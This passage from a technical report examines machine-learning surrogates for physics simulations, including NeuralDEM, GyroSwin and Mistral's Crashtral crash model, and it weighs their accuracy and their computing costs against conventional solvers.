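With $L = 1$, the errors add up to at most $100\,\varepsilon$ after 100 steps. With $L = 1.05$, the upper bound after 100 steps is about $2{,}600\,\varepsilon$. In that case, halving the one-step error would delay the same total error by only about 14 steps.

The one-step error may also grow during a run. In ordinary training, the network receives correct states from the solver, but in use it receives its own slightly wrong predictions, which may be unlike anything in the training data. Developers can reduce this problem by training the network over several steps at once. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) describes this method for car crashes. The predicted displacements stayed close to the solver's throughout the crash, but the accelerations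 were less accurate.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so even two runs of the same solver soon diverge if their starting states differ slightly. Their long-term averages can still agree. If $u(t)$ is the state at time $t$ and $q$ is a quantity of interest, such as the heat leaving a plasma, a system with this property satisfies

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T q(u(t))\,dt = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim P}\,[q(u)]$$

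Here $P$ is the distribution of states that the system visits under given operating conditions. Physicists call such a system ergodic. A surrogate cannot match the solver's exact state for long, so it should reproduce $P$ and the averages that follow from $P$.

### Grains in a stream of gas

In a fluidised bed reactor, gas enters through the bottom and lifts the grains until they churn like a boiling liquid. The solver must compute the grains and the gas together because each pushes on the other. Emmi AI's example had 500,000 grains and 160,000 gas cells, and simulating three seconds of flow took six hours on 64 processor cores.

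NeuralDEM advances this system by 0.01 seconds at a time, equal to 4,000 solver steps for the grains and 40 for the gas. The network has about 850 million parameters and extends the UPT architecture. One main branch processes the grains' movement, and another processes the gas velocity and the share of space the grains fill. The two branches exchange information through attention. A side branch uses information from both to predict how well the grains have mixed, but does not influence the main branches.

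The researchers simulated 76 gas speeds, each with six initial arrangements of grains. They trained the network on three-second sequences at 60 of the speeds. For the final test, they ran four new 28-second simulations, which required 2,800 consecutive predictions.

NeuralDEM remained stable throughout. Its maps of the averages and fluctuations in gas speed and grain concentration closely resembled the solver's. The total amount of solid material did not drift, which is an important check for a model that does not count grains. The predicted mixing was very accurate at a low gas speed and followed the general trend at higher speeds, where the flow is more chaotic.

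These results show that a network can run almost ten times longer than its training sequences without breaking down. They are harder to compare with the hopper results because the researchers presented them as maps and curves, without overall error figures. All the simulations used the same reactor shape and varied only the gas speed and the initial arrangement. They left out heat transfer and chemical reactions, which matter in many industrial reactors. The researchers acknowledged that both test cases were smaller and simpler than real processes.

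### Turbulence in a fusion reactor

A fusion reactor heats hydrogen to hundreds of millions of degrees and uses magnetic fields to confine the plasma, a gas of charged particles. Turbulence in the plasma carries heat towards the wall, which makes fusion harder to sustain. *GyroSwin* (Paischer, Galletti and colleagues, 2025) presents a network trained to predict this turbulence and the heat it carries.

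A fluid solver stores one velocity at each point, but plasma particles at the same place can move at very different velocities. The solver therefore needs a distribution function, which gives the density of particles for each combination of position and velocity. Three coordinates for position and three for velocity would make six dimensions. Charged particles circle rapidly around magnetic field lines, however, and averaging over their position on the circle removes one dimension. The remaining function is

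$$f = f(x, y, s, v_\parallel, \mu)$$

where $x$, $y$ and $s$ give the position, $v_\parallel$ is the velocity along the magnetic field, and $\mu$ represents the motion around it. Each state in the *GyroSwin* data fills a grid of $85 \times 32 \times 16 \times 32 \times 8$, or about 11 million points.

Without collisions, the function changes according to

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial t} + \mathcal{L}f + \mathbf{v}_\chi \cdot \nabla f = 0$$

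The term $\mathcal{L}f$ covers motion along the field lines and the drifts and forces that the magnetic field causes. The last term describes particles drifting in an electric field that they themselves produce. It takes the most computation because it links all the waves in the plasma to one another.

Reactor designers often use a quasilinear model, which drops this term and needs less computation. It calculates each wave separately and estimates the total heat transport with a formula fitted to full simulations. Interactions between waves also create zonal flows, bands of moving plasma that tear eddies apart and limit the turbulence, but the quasilinear model does not compute these flows.

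GyroSwin predicts the full five-dimensional function one step at a time. It is a transformer that divides the grid into small blocks and applies attention only within local windows, then shifts the windows so that information can spread between them. It doesn't use UPT's supernodes or AB-UPT's anchors. The network compresses the grid and then expands it, a design called a U-Net. It takes the zonal flow as a separate input and has additional parts that predict the electric potential and the heat transport.

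The researchers ran 255 simulations with different temperature and density gradients and magnetic field settings. They trained on 241 and tested on six within the range of the training data and five outside it. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in average heat transport, in the simulation's own units. All the methods had access to the 241 training simulations.

| Method | Error within the range | Error outside the range |
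|---|---|---|
| Quasilinear model | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| Simple neural network | 49.5 | 35.0 |
| Gaussian process regression | 37.0 | 25.9 |
| GyroSwin, 90 million parameters | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| GyroSwin, 1 billion parameters | 18.4 | 26.4 |

The simple neural network and the Gaussian process, a statistical method for fitting smooth curves, estimate heat transport directly from the four operating settings. Always predicting zero heat transport would give an error of about 120, and the smaller GyroSwin's error was around 14% of that.

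Paischer and colleagues' main results gave a comparison more flattering to GyroSwin, in which the methods that need less computation had learned from only 48 simulations. The quasilinear model's errors were then 89 and 95. When all the methods could use the full data, GyroSwin was still clearly more accurate within the training range. Outside that range, the billion-parameter version did no better than the Gaussian process, and the smaller version's lead is uncertain because there were only five test simulations. When GyroSwin was also trained on only 48 simulations, it had no advantage over the Gaussian process in either test.

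GyroSwin predicts more than a single heat value. Its largest version also predicted how much each wave contributes to heat transport, and those predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the solver's results, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the quasilinear model. Its predictions of zonal flows were less reliable. They usually looked like a smoothed version of the solver's flows, often with too large an amplitude, and in some tests they were entirely wrong.

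Errors also built up over time. The largest version's predictions stayed correlated with the solver's for about 110 steps, but the researchers counted any correlation above 0.1, which is very weak. In an example they plotted, the overall structure held for about ten steps. The heat estimates depended heavily on training the network to predict heat transport directly, which reduced the error from 116 to 47 in a test with 48 training simulations. NeuralDEM similarly learns quantities such as mixing directly because it cannot follow each grain accurately.

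*A Shortcut to Statistically Steady-State Turbulence with Flow Matching* (2026) proposes skipping the steps altogether. Simulations with the same settings but different starting states settle into turbulence with the same statistics, so the path to that state doesn't affect those statistics. The paper's model, GyroFlow, generates turbulent states directly from the operating settings using flow matching, a method that turns random noise into samples.

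The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) worked on GyroSwin with JKU and Emmi AI. In December 2025, UKAEA's *Modelling a star in a jar* reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, with runs taking seconds instead of hours or days. The network's timings are consistent with runs of seconds, since one step takes 12 to 15 milliseconds on an NVIDIA H100 and the 186 turbulent states in a typical run therefore take two to three seconds. The thousandfold figure is harder to check, because the operation counts Paischer and colleagues give for it, 4,200 billion and 756 billion, differ by a factor of less than six.

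UKAEA plans to study how GyroSwin could help design STEP, a planned British fusion power plant that may require millions of simulations. The present version is not ready for that because it covers only turbulence caused by differences in ion temperature. It also assumes electrons respond passively, which halves the solver's computation but leaves out part of the physics.

### Injection moulding and power grids

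Injection moulding provides the most direct evidence that AB-UPT itself can transfer to other physics. NeuralMould, a variant of AB-UPT, models molten plastic, which behaves very differently from air because its viscosity changes as it flows and it cools and solidifies in the mould. Emmi AI also built conservation of the flow rate into the model. SIMCON says its version works on new part shapes without retraining.

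The evidence comes from the two companies that developed the product. Emmi AI mentions tests on more than 1,000 real products, but does not break down its 5% error by pressure, temperature and shear rate. Mistral's list of research papers contains none on injection moulding, so outsiders have no detailed results to examine.

There is even less evidence for Emmi AI's work on power grids, for which neither company has published a model, test or product. A grid is a network of lines and substations, so success in predicting fields in air or plastic is little evidence of how well a model would predict a grid's behaviour. Grid operators do need speed, since a large American one checks about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*.

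### Retraining or a single model

Emmi AI said that all its models follow "unified principles", including shared modelling assumptions and a standard software architecture. The published networks are transformers that learn from solver results, and most derive from UPT, but they otherwise differ considerably.

| Network | Physics | Main design | Treatment of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB-UPT | Air around cars and aircraft | Anchors and branches | Predicts one average or steady flow |
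| NeuralDEM, hopper | Slowly flowing grains | Small network with separate output branches | Takes the time as an input |
| NeuralDEM, fluidised bed | Grains and gas | UPT with linked branches | Steps of 0.01 seconds |
| GyroSwin | Fusion plasma | Local attention on a five-dimensional grid | Steps of 120 solver steps |

These examples support Mistral's claim for several kinds of physics if "the same model class" means transformers trained on solver data. If it means AB-UPT, the published evidence is mostly about airflow, along with a promising but poorly documented application to injection moulding. Mistral also lists lithography optics, signal integrity in electronics and underground reservoirs as applications, but the research papers it cites don't cover them.

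To retrain a network, a manufacturer has to produce new simulations and may have to redesign the network. NeuralDEM needed 800 training simulations for hoppers and another 360 for one fluidised bed, and its developers said it still required a lot of data to cover different shapes and materials. Fine-tuning could reduce the amount of new data needed if training on one kind of physics helped with another. The NeuralDEM and GyroSwin experiments did not test this, because the researchers trained each network on its own problem.

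A single model for many kinds of physics would be a much larger step. In Alkin and colleagues' aircraft tests, even combining two flight speeds in one network did not improve the results. Mistral's own physics foundation model, Crashtral, is limited to vehicle crashes.

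## How does Mistral's crash model work, and what did its tests show?

Crashtral predicts how a whole vehicle's structure deforms when it hits a rigid wall head-on. In Mistral's tests, its predictions differed from a solver's results by about 7 millimetres on average for a pickup truck it had trained on. For a pickup it hadn't trained on, the error was 106 millimetres, which fell to 17 after further training on 100 simulations of that truck. Crashtral is therefore a useful starting point for a new vehicle, but a carmaker still has to simulate some crashes of that vehicle to train the model further.

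### What a crash simulation computes

An engineer sets up a crash simulation by specifying the vehicle's mesh, its materials, the obstacle and the impact speed. In Altair's *RD-T*, a tutorial for the solver Radioss, a simplified car hits a rigid pole at 15.6 metres per second (56 km/h). The car's steel has a density of 7,900 kilograms per cubic metre and a stiffness (Young's modulus) of 210,000 megapascals (MPa), and it starts to deform permanently at a stress of 200 MPa.

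The solver applies Newton's second law to every node, a point where neighbouring elements meet:

$$m_i \frac{d^2 \mathbf{x}_i}{dt^2} = \mathbf{F}_i^{\text{contact}} - \mathbf{F}_i^{\text{internal}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the node's share of the vehicle's mass and $\mathbf{x}_i$ is its position. The contact force comes from surfaces that touch, and the internal force comes from the surrounding elements, which resist stretching and bending. Steel springs back after a small load, but a larger one leaves some permanent deformation, which the solver records as plastic strain. The metal also hardens as it deforms, so its resistance depends on how it has already deformed during the crash.

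The solver has to advance in very small steps, because no step may last longer than a sound wave takes to cross the smallest element. With the tutorial's steel and elements 5 millimetres long, the limit is about

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ell}{\sqrt{E/\rho}} = \frac{0.005\ \text{m}}{5{,}160\ \text{m/s}} \approx 1\ \text{microsecond}$$

where $\ell$ is the element's length, $E$ the stiffness and $\rho$ the density. A crash that lasts a tenth of a second therefore takes about 100,000 steps.

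Contact and buckling make the result hard to predict. Two surfaces exert no force on each other until they meet, and then the force rises abruptly. The solver must keep checking which surfaces touch, including those of a single part that folds onto itself. A hollow beam at the front of a car stays nearly straight as the load on it grows, then suddenly buckles at one spot. It may crumple like an accordion, which absorbs a lot of energy, or bend sideways, which absorbs much less and leaves other parts to take the load. A small change in the metal's thickness can determine which happens.

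Crashes are hard for a surrogate to predict because they involve abrupt changes, and a neural network needs more examples to learn abrupt relationships than gradual ones. Averaging over time made the airflow around a car easier to predict, but it does not help with crashes, because a crash is a single sequence of events and engineers need to know what happens at each stage.

### Earlier crash models

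Researchers had done little work on neural networks for structural crashes before 2025. The October 2025 study that trained networks over several time steps at once, *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning*, therefore described itself as exploratory. It compared Transolver with MeshGraphNet, a network in which each node exchanges messages with its neighbours. *BAT-NO* (2026) points out that it may take many rounds of messages to carry the effect of a load across a large mesh, and in a crash the force on the bumper soon reaches the cabin.

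In the October study, Transolver tracked displacements well, but its accelerations, and to a lesser degree its velocities, were inaccurate. The researchers suspected that the cause was the training loss, which measured only errors in displacement. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* thus ran into a general problem, because taking a rate of change magnifies rapid errors. Suppose that the predicted position of a point wobbles around the correct one with amplitude $\varepsilon$ and frequency $f$. Then

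$$e(t) = \varepsilon \sin(2\pi f t), \qquad \max|\dot{e}| = 2\pi f\,\varepsilon, \qquad \max|\ddot{e}| = (2\pi f)^2\,\varepsilon$$

A wobble of 1 millimetre in the predicted position, at 50 cycles per second, would be invisible in a picture of the deformed car. But it would produce a velocity error of 0.3 metres per second and an acceleration error of 99 metres per second squared, or ten times the acceleration of gravity (10 g). A car that stops evenly from 56 km/h over 65 centimetres decelerates at 19 g, so the error would be about half the deceleration itself. Injuries depend on how abruptly the occupants slow down, so a model that predicts shapes accurately can still be of limited use for judging safety.

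Several groups published work on full-vehicle crashes in 2026. *High-Fidelity Industrial Crash Dynamics Prediction via Geometry-Aware Operator Learning* used GeoTransolver, Transolver's successor, and judged that it followed the rapid deceleration at the driver's and passenger's positions well. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* covered side impacts against a pole. The Spanish carmaker SEAT supplied the vehicle model, and both that model and the simulations are confidential.

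In May 2026, Elrefaie and his colleagues publicly released the data for *CarCrashNet*, which includes 825 full-vehicle simulations based on a Dodge Neon, a Toyota Yaris and a Chevrolet Silverado, and more than 14,000 simulations of a bumper beam hitting a pole. They also introduced CrashSolver, a network for full-vehicle crashes that Mistral later used for comparison.

### The training data

Mistral's researchers ran 55,049 full-vehicle simulations with OpenRadioss, the open-source version of Radioss, as Razzaq (2026) reported in *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model*. That is 67 times as many as in *CarCrashNet*. Luminary Cloud trained its crash model, SHIFT-Crash, on 5,000 simulations of a single car, the 2010 Toyota Yaris, according to DEVELOP3D's *Luminary launches Shift-Crash, AI for full-vehicle crash prediction*.

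The simulations cover variants of ten vehicles, using public finite element models from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, and a research centre for collision safety, CCSA. For pre-training, Mistral used 39,824 simulations of eight of the vehicles, with meshes of 0.7 to 2.7 million nodes. BMW's archive of more than a petabyte of crash simulations belongs to a separate project with Mistral.

In every simulation, the vehicle hits a rigid wall head-on, across its full width, at 56.3 km/h (35 miles per hour), the speed NHTSA uses for the frontal crash test in its safety ratings. Crashtral takes the impact speed as an input, but it cannot learn the effect of speed from simulations that all use the same one. To predict crashes at 40 or 64 km/h, someone would first have to train it on crashes at other speeds.

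### From mesh to tokens

Crashtral uses a transformer architecture called Armadillo. It takes the vehicle's mesh, a list of the vehicle's parts and the connections between them, the impact speed and a time after impact. It predicts how far each node of the mesh has moved by that time. For the thin sheets that make up most of the body, it also predicts the plastic strain and the von Mises stress, a single number that engineers compare with the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently.

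Armadillo first divides each part, such as a door panel or a beam, into patches of at most 128 neighbouring elements. It measures distance between elements along the metal's surface instead of straight through space. The opposite walls of a hollow beam may be only a few centimetres apart, but they can bend in different directions, so they should not share a patch.

Each patch becomes one token, so a mesh of about a million elements gives roughly 10,000 tokens. Attention then computes 100 million pairs in each block, instead of the trillion it would compute if each element were a token. AB-UPT's sparse sampling works for airflow because airflow depends mostly on the broad shape of the body. Armadillo's patches cover every element, which matters in a crash because a small crease or a stiffened edge can determine where a beam folds.

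The patch tokens then attend to one another across the whole vehicle, so a patch on the bumper can influence one in the floor within a single block. MeshGraphNet would have to pass that information along the mesh. Armadillo also has a token for each part, and attention among these tokens represents how whole parts push on each other, such as when the engine moves back against the cabin wall.

Spot welds, bolts, joints and adhesives have their own tokens, which exchange information with the patches they hold together. Two overlapping sheets of steel can look the same to a network whether they are loose or welded, but they behave very differently under load. The connector tokens give the network direct information about whether the sheets are joined.

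### Predicting the motion from coarse to fine

After the attention blocks, Armadillo works out the motion in stages. In outline, the displacement of node $i$ at time $t$ is a sum of three contributions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{u}}_i(t) = \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{part}}(t) + \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{patch}}(t) + \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{node}}(t)$$

The part contribution shifts and rotates a whole part without changing its shape. The patch contribution moves each patch relative to its part and can also curve it with a quadratic function of position. The node contribution corrects whatever the smooth curves cannot represent, such as a sharp crease.

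This division suits the way a car moves in a crash. After the front hits the wall, the rear may travel more than half a metre before it stops, while barely changing shape. Predicting that distance separately for each of a million nodes would leave small random differences between neighbours and make flat metal look rough. Armadillo moves the tailgate as one piece and uses the finest stage only for small corrections.

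The network predicts the state at the requested time directly, as NeuralDEM does for the hopper. Errors therefore don't build up as they do in step-by-step models, such as Transolver in the October 2025 study. *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the model tracks stress every five milliseconds, which gives about 20 states for a crash lasting a tenth of a second.

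One disadvantage of direct prediction is that the network must estimate the combined effect of every fold and contact from the undamaged vehicle, whereas the solver computes each of them on the way to the final shape. Predictions for different times may also be inconsistent. Plastic strain, for example, cannot decrease during a crash, but direct prediction alone could give a slightly lower value at 60 milliseconds than at 55.

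### Accuracy on a familiar vehicle

Mistral's researchers first compared Armadillo with seven other architectures on crashes of one vehicle, which they called Pickup 1. They tested a small version of Armadillo with 29 million parameters, a medium one with 358 million and a large one with 1.5 billion. The strongest competitor was a network called SMART. The table shows the average displacement errors Razzaq reported.

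| Size | Armadillo | SMART | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 7.80 mm | 9.22 mm | 15% |
| Medium | 7.33 mm | 8.81 mm | 17% |
| Large | 7.11 mm | 8.48 mm | 16% |

Even the small Armadillo was more accurate than the large SMART, and Armadillo took less computing to train. An error of 7 millimetres is a little over 1% of the distance the rear of a car typically travels in such a crash, but it is large compared with the thickness of sheet steel. It is also an average over the whole vehicle, so errors can be bigger at the front, where the metal folds.

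Armadillo's advantage was greater in predicting how the metal bends. Its average bending error was 0.71°, compared with 0.92° for CrashSolver and 2.83° for SMART. SMART came second in displacement, but its bending error was four times Armadillo's, so a network can place nodes fairly accurately and still get the shape of the folds wrong. The shape matters because a beam absorbs energy where it folds.

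### Predicting the load on occupants

Crashtral predicts what happens to the vehicle's structure and does not simulate the people inside. Engineers can still estimate how severe the crash would be for them from the way the cabin slows down. One common measure is the occupant load criterion (OLC), which imagines an occupant with a perfect seat belt. At first the occupant keeps moving at the impact speed, until they are 65 millimetres further forward in the cabin. The belt then slows them at a constant rate, chosen so that they stop moving relative to the cabin after another 235 millimetres. If $v(t)$ is the speed of the cabin and $v_0$ the impact speed, the constant deceleration $a$ satisfies

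$$\int_0^{t_1} \left[v_0 - v(t)\right] dt = 0.065\ \text{m}, \qquad \int_{t_1}^{t_2} \left[v_0 - a(t - t_1) - v(t)\right] dt = 0.235\ \text{m}$$

$$v_0 - a(t_2 - t_1) = v(t_2)$$

where $t_1$ is the moment when the belt starts to hold the occupant and $t_2$ the moment when occupant and cabin reach the same speed. The OLC is $a$ divided by the acceleration of gravity, so its unit is the g. For the car that stops evenly from 56.3 km/h over 65 centimetres, the OLC is 23 g. It exceeds the car's own 19 g because the occupant starts to slow down later. A lower value means a gentler crash.

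On 128 crashes that Mistral kept out of training, the predicted OLC differed from the solver's by 0.56 g on average, or about 2.4% of the value in this example. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.96. Together, these figures imply that the OLC's standard deviation across these crashes was at least 2.8 g, five times the average error. The model can therefore distinguish a gentle design from a harsh one, but it may not reliably rank two designs that are half a g apart.

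Schock (2026), in *Mistral Crashtral*, gave the results of another test, on 873 pickup crashes, for three measures of how the vehicle slows down.

| Measure | Mistral's model | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Change in speed | 0.36% | 0.45% |
| Occupant load criterion | 0.70% | 0.82% |
| Peak deceleration (5 ms) | 5.65% | 7.37% |

Mistral's model had the lower error on all three measures. Its error in peak deceleration was about eight times its error in OLC, which fits the earlier calculation about rates of change. The change in speed and the OLC depend on the whole crash, so brief errors of opposite sign largely cancel, while the peak depends on a few milliseconds. Acceleration, the weak point of the October 2025 study, is therefore still the hardest of these quantities to predict, but an error of less than 6% is small enough for comparing designs early on.

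### One model for eight vehicles

The tests on Pickup 1 show that Armadillo is a good architecture, but they don't show that a single model can serve many vehicles. To test that, Mistral's researchers trained one general model on all eight pre-training vehicles and compared it with eight specialists, each trained on one vehicle. They gave both approaches the same amount of computing. O'Shei (2026) reported in *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* that the general model with 1.5 billion parameters was more accurate than the specialists.

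The general model most likely did better than the specialists because crashes of one vehicle contain information about crashes of another. Thin steel beams buckle and spot welds transfer loads in similar ways in a small car and a pickup. Dividing its training among eight vehicles could easily have made the general model worse, but it also had more data. If each specialist trained on all the simulations of its vehicle, it had about 5,000 on average, while the general model had another 35,000 from the other vehicles.

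Razzaq noted that the result depends on scale. A small network may lack the capacity to represent eight different vehicles as well as eight small networks could. AB-UPT's results for two flight speeds also showed that combining data does not always help.

Mistral describes the improvement with size and data as a scaling law similar to those for language models. A scaling law relates a model's error $E$ to its number of parameters $N$, often in the form

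$$E(N) \approx c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant and a larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement. The Pickup 1 results give a rough idea of $\alpha$ for a single vehicle:

$$\alpha \approx \frac{\ln(7.80/7.11)}{\ln(1{,}500/29)} \approx 0.023$$

At this rate, a network with ten times as many parameters has an error only about 5% lower. The large version is 52 times the size of the small one, and its error was 9% lower, a smaller difference than the one between Armadillo and SMART at the same size. The small version may therefore be enough for a carmaker that has a limited budget and wants to model variants of one vehicle.

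Model size appears to matter more when the data cover many vehicles. Mistral reports that the general model kept improving with more parameters and more simulations, and that the 1.5-billion-parameter version was the most accurate. But the results cover only three model sizes and eight vehicles, which is a narrow basis for predicting how a much larger model would perform. Scaling laws for language models are based on many more training runs over a far wider range of sizes.

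### Adapting to a new vehicle or a finer mesh

A carmaker developing a new vehicle has no archive of simulations for it, so the most useful test is on a vehicle absent from the model's training data. When Mistral's researchers applied Crashtral to such a pickup, the average displacement error was 106.2 millimetres, about 15 times the error of the large Armadillo on Pickup 1. With errors of that size, an engineer could not tell whether the engine would reach the cabin. Fine-tuning on 100 simulations of the new pickup reduced the error to 16.9 millimetres.

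Fine-tuning removed 84% of the error, but the model's predictions were still more than twice as far from the solver's as on Pickup 1. Mistral's claim of "millimeter-scale accuracy" fits vehicles for which the model has plenty of data, and its claim that the model generalises across vehicles holds only after some further training.

Mistral also measured how many simulations of an unfamiliar truck the model needed to reach a set accuracy. Crashtral needed 44, while the best single-vehicle model needed 108, according to Schock. Pre-training on eight vehicles therefore saved 64 simulations, or 59%. This helps most early in a vehicle's development, when engineers have run few simulations and can still change the structure easily. Later, a large carmaker may have thousands of simulations of the same vehicle, so saving 64 would make little difference.

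Crashtral saved the most simulations in a test with finer meshes. Its pre-training meshes have at most 2.7 million nodes, but carmakers use more than 20 million for their most detailed models. Adapting Crashtral to meshes ten times finer than those in its pre-training data took one-eighteenth as many simulations as training a model from scratch. Faisal put the resulting error at about 3%.

This saving could matter a lot because detailed simulations take much more computing. If a mesh has ten times as many elements, each covers a tenth of the area and its sides are $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times shorter. The solver then needs about 3.2 times as many time steps, so the total computation grows by a factor of about 32. A company could train a model mainly on coarse simulations and run detailed ones only for fine-tuning, as GP-UPT did with low-accuracy and accurate simulations of airflow.

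The model trained from scratch had no prior knowledge of crashes, which made it a weaker baseline than the single-vehicle model in the truck test. So the factor of 18 does not mean that pre-training helps seven times as much with a new mesh as with a new truck.

Pre-training on a different kind of physics has been less successful. *SimpFlow* (2026) pre-trains a network on simplified fluid flows, then tests it on predicting the maximum stress at each point of a crashing car. The table compares its error with that of a network without pre-training, on a scale where 1 is the error of always predicting zero.

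| Training crashes | Without pre-training | With pre-training on flows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.551 | 0.479 |
| 40 | 0.315 | 0.384 |
| 60 | 0.172 | 0.185 |
| 80 | 0.124 | 0.123 |

Pre-training reduced the error by 13% with 20 crashes, when both networks were still very inaccurate. It increased the error by 22% with 40 crashes and made no real difference with 80. These figures come from one training run per setting, so some of the variation may be chance. They still suggest that Crashtral's advantage comes from learning about crashes specifically, and that a general physics model might not predict them well.

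### How general the model is

Crashtral adapted to the new pickup and the finer meshes with little extra training, as a foundation model should. Its data include many simulations, but they cover a narrow range of cases.

The 39,824 pre-training simulations cover only eight vehicles, with thousands of variants of each. A network can therefore learn much more from them about the effects of changing a given vehicle than about the differences between vehicles. This probably explains why the zero-shot error was so high, and it suggests that data on new vehicles would improve generalisation more than further variants of the same eight. Carmakers have such data but rarely share them. Mistral plans to let carmakers fine-tune the model on their own computers, which would help each one individually but would not broaden the public model.

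Crashtral is limited even more by its training on a single type of impact, the full-width frontal crash, in which the beams on both sides of the car share the load. If only part of the front hits the obstacle, one side carries most of the load, the car may rotate, and parts that hardly deformed in the training data may affect the outcome most. In a side impact, the doors and the pillars between them have to protect the occupants with very little space to crumple. Mistral plans to add side and rear impacts in later versions.

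O'Shei called unusual crumple zones and new composite materials the real test of the model. Composites often splinter or separate into layers instead of folding like steel, so a network trained on steel could predict a plausible but wrong deformation.

The evidence therefore supports calling Crashtral a general model for full-width frontal crashes of vehicles similar to those in its data, provided that the user can supply a few dozen simulations of each new vehicle. There is not yet enough evidence to say that it has learned crash physics in general.

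### Release

Crashtral belongs to Mistral's "Forged" family, a series of specialised models for businesses that also includes Timestral and Clipstral. The early preview is for partners and customers, including the carmaker Stellantis, and is not yet for production use. In an online demonstration, anyone can compare the model's predictions with the solver's results, or change a vehicle's design and watch the predicted crash.

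Mistral has promised to publish the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in January 2027. Carmakers could then run the model on their own computers, which matters to them because crash data reveal the design of unreleased vehicles. Dotson quoted Neil Ashton, now Mistral's vice president of computational engineering, as saying the industry is "deeply sensitive about its IP and its data". After the release, Mistral plans to help companies fine-tune the model through Forge, its service for adapting models to a customer's data. Mistral has not announced a price.

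## How much time and computing does the approach save?

A trained model can cut the time for one simulation from hours or days to seconds, or to a few minutes for a detailed crash simulation. But someone first has to run the solver hundreds or thousands of times to produce the training data, and engineers still use the solver to check the best designs, so a whole design study speeds up far less than a single prediction. The saving in computing depends mainly on whether a company has to produce the training data itself.

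### Time for one prediction

Alkin and colleagues timed AB-UPT on the SUVs from SHIFT-SUV. The model took about 2.1 seconds to predict pressure and friction at three million surface points, which is enough to calculate the drag. Adding the 45 million points in the surrounding air brought the time to 33.6 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of points, as the anchor design implies, all 149 million cells of a DrivAerML saloon would take under two minutes. The solver took around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores.

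The aircraft network took 8.4 seconds for three million surface points, four times as long as the car network, probably because it used more precise 32-bit numbers. Its developers found that these gave much better results for aircraft. Engineers who only want drag and lift can use a coarser 200,000-point surface from the CAD file and get an answer in 0.6 seconds.

Outside researchers have also found AB-UPT to be fast. In CarBench, Elrefaie and colleagues measured a run time of 31 milliseconds for 10,000 surface points on an NVIDIA A100, an older GPU. Mistral's claim of "on the order of seconds, on a single GPU" is therefore fair for airflow around a car.

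A detailed crash takes longer. Razzaq reported that Crashtral needs 9 seconds on one NVIDIA H200 for a single frame, the state of the vehicle at one moment, on a mesh of 20 million nodes. At about 20 frames per crash, the full sequence takes

$$20 \times 9\ \text{s} = 180\ \text{s} = 3\ \text{minutes}$$

An engineer who only wants the final shape needs one frame, but calculating the occupant load criterion requires all the frames. Since Crashtral predicts each moment independently, 20 GPUs could compute them in parallel in 9 seconds. One GPU would take three minutes, which is still 480 times faster than the 24 hours Mistral gives as the upper limit for a solver run on the most detailed vehicle models.

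### The cost of data and training

Mistral used about 12 million core-hours to simulate the 55,049 crashes in its dataset, or about 218 core-hours per crash. DEVELOP3D reports that simulating a frontal crash at this speed typically takes 10 to 12 hours, which would be consistent with using about 20 cores.

Carmakers' own simulations are often much larger. A mesh with ten times as many elements takes about 32 times as much computing, so simulating a crash on such a mesh would need around 7,000 core-hours. That is equivalent to running 290 cores for a day, which fits Mistral's description of industrial runs on hundreds or thousands of cores.

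Accurate airflow simulations take even more computing. Simulating the 500 saloons in DrivAerML took about 61,000 core-hours each, or roughly 31 million in total, two and a half times as much as all of Mistral's crash simulations. The work would have occupied a 1,536-core cluster for more than two years, so a carmaker needs either a much larger cluster or an archive of past results.

Training AB-UPT takes little computing by comparison. On the SUVs, the standard version trained for 13.5 hours on one NVIDIA H100 and the larger version for 22.3 hours. The aircraft networks took about 25 hours each. Transolver took 9.5 hours on the SUVs, an ordinary transformer 16.5 and DoMINO 35. Each figure covers one training run, and developers usually need several to find good settings.

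If one GPU-hour costs as much as 100 core-hours, a day of training on one GPU costs as much as 2,400 core-hours. That is 4% of the core-hours needed for one accurate car simulation, or enough for 11 of Mistral's crash simulations. The price ratio varies between providers, so this comparison only gives a sense of scale.

### When the savings cover the cost

Suppose that a company runs the solver $N$ times to produce training data. It then evaluates $M$ designs with the surrogate and checks a share $f$ of them with the solver. Let $C_s$ be the cost of one solver run, $C_t$ the cost of training and $C_p$ the cost of one prediction. Evaluating every design with the solver would cost $M C_s$. Using the surrogate costs

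$$N C_s + C_t + M C_p + f M C_s$$

The two amounts are equal when the number of designs is

$$M^* = \frac{N C_s + C_t}{(1-f)\,C_s - C_p}$$

At that point the company has avoided $(1-f)M^*$ solver runs, and every further design saves money. If training and prediction cost very little compared with the solver, the formula reduces to $N/(1-f)$. A company that checks 10% of its designs then breaks even after evaluating about 11% more designs than it simulated for training. The table applies this formula to published datasets, without the GPU costs.

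| Source of the model | Solver runs for data | Core-hours | Designs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash model on the scale of Crashtral | 55,049 | 12 million | 61,200 |
| Crash model for one vehicle | 5,000 | 1.1 million | 5,600 |
| Crashtral, fine-tuned on a new vehicle | 100 | 21,800 | 111 |
| AB-UPT, trained on accurate car simulations | 500 | 31 million | 556 |

The one-vehicle row uses the size of Luminary Cloud's dataset for the Toyota Yaris. Fine-tuning needs far less data, but the resulting model may be less accurate, as it was in Mistral's tests.

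GPU costs barely affect the airflow example, but they matter for fine-tuning. At the assumed price, each day of training on one GPU raises the break-even point for the crash models by 12 designs. Ten days would more than double the break-even point for the company that fine-tunes Crashtral, from 111 designs to 233, but raise it by only 2% for the company that builds its own one-vehicle model.

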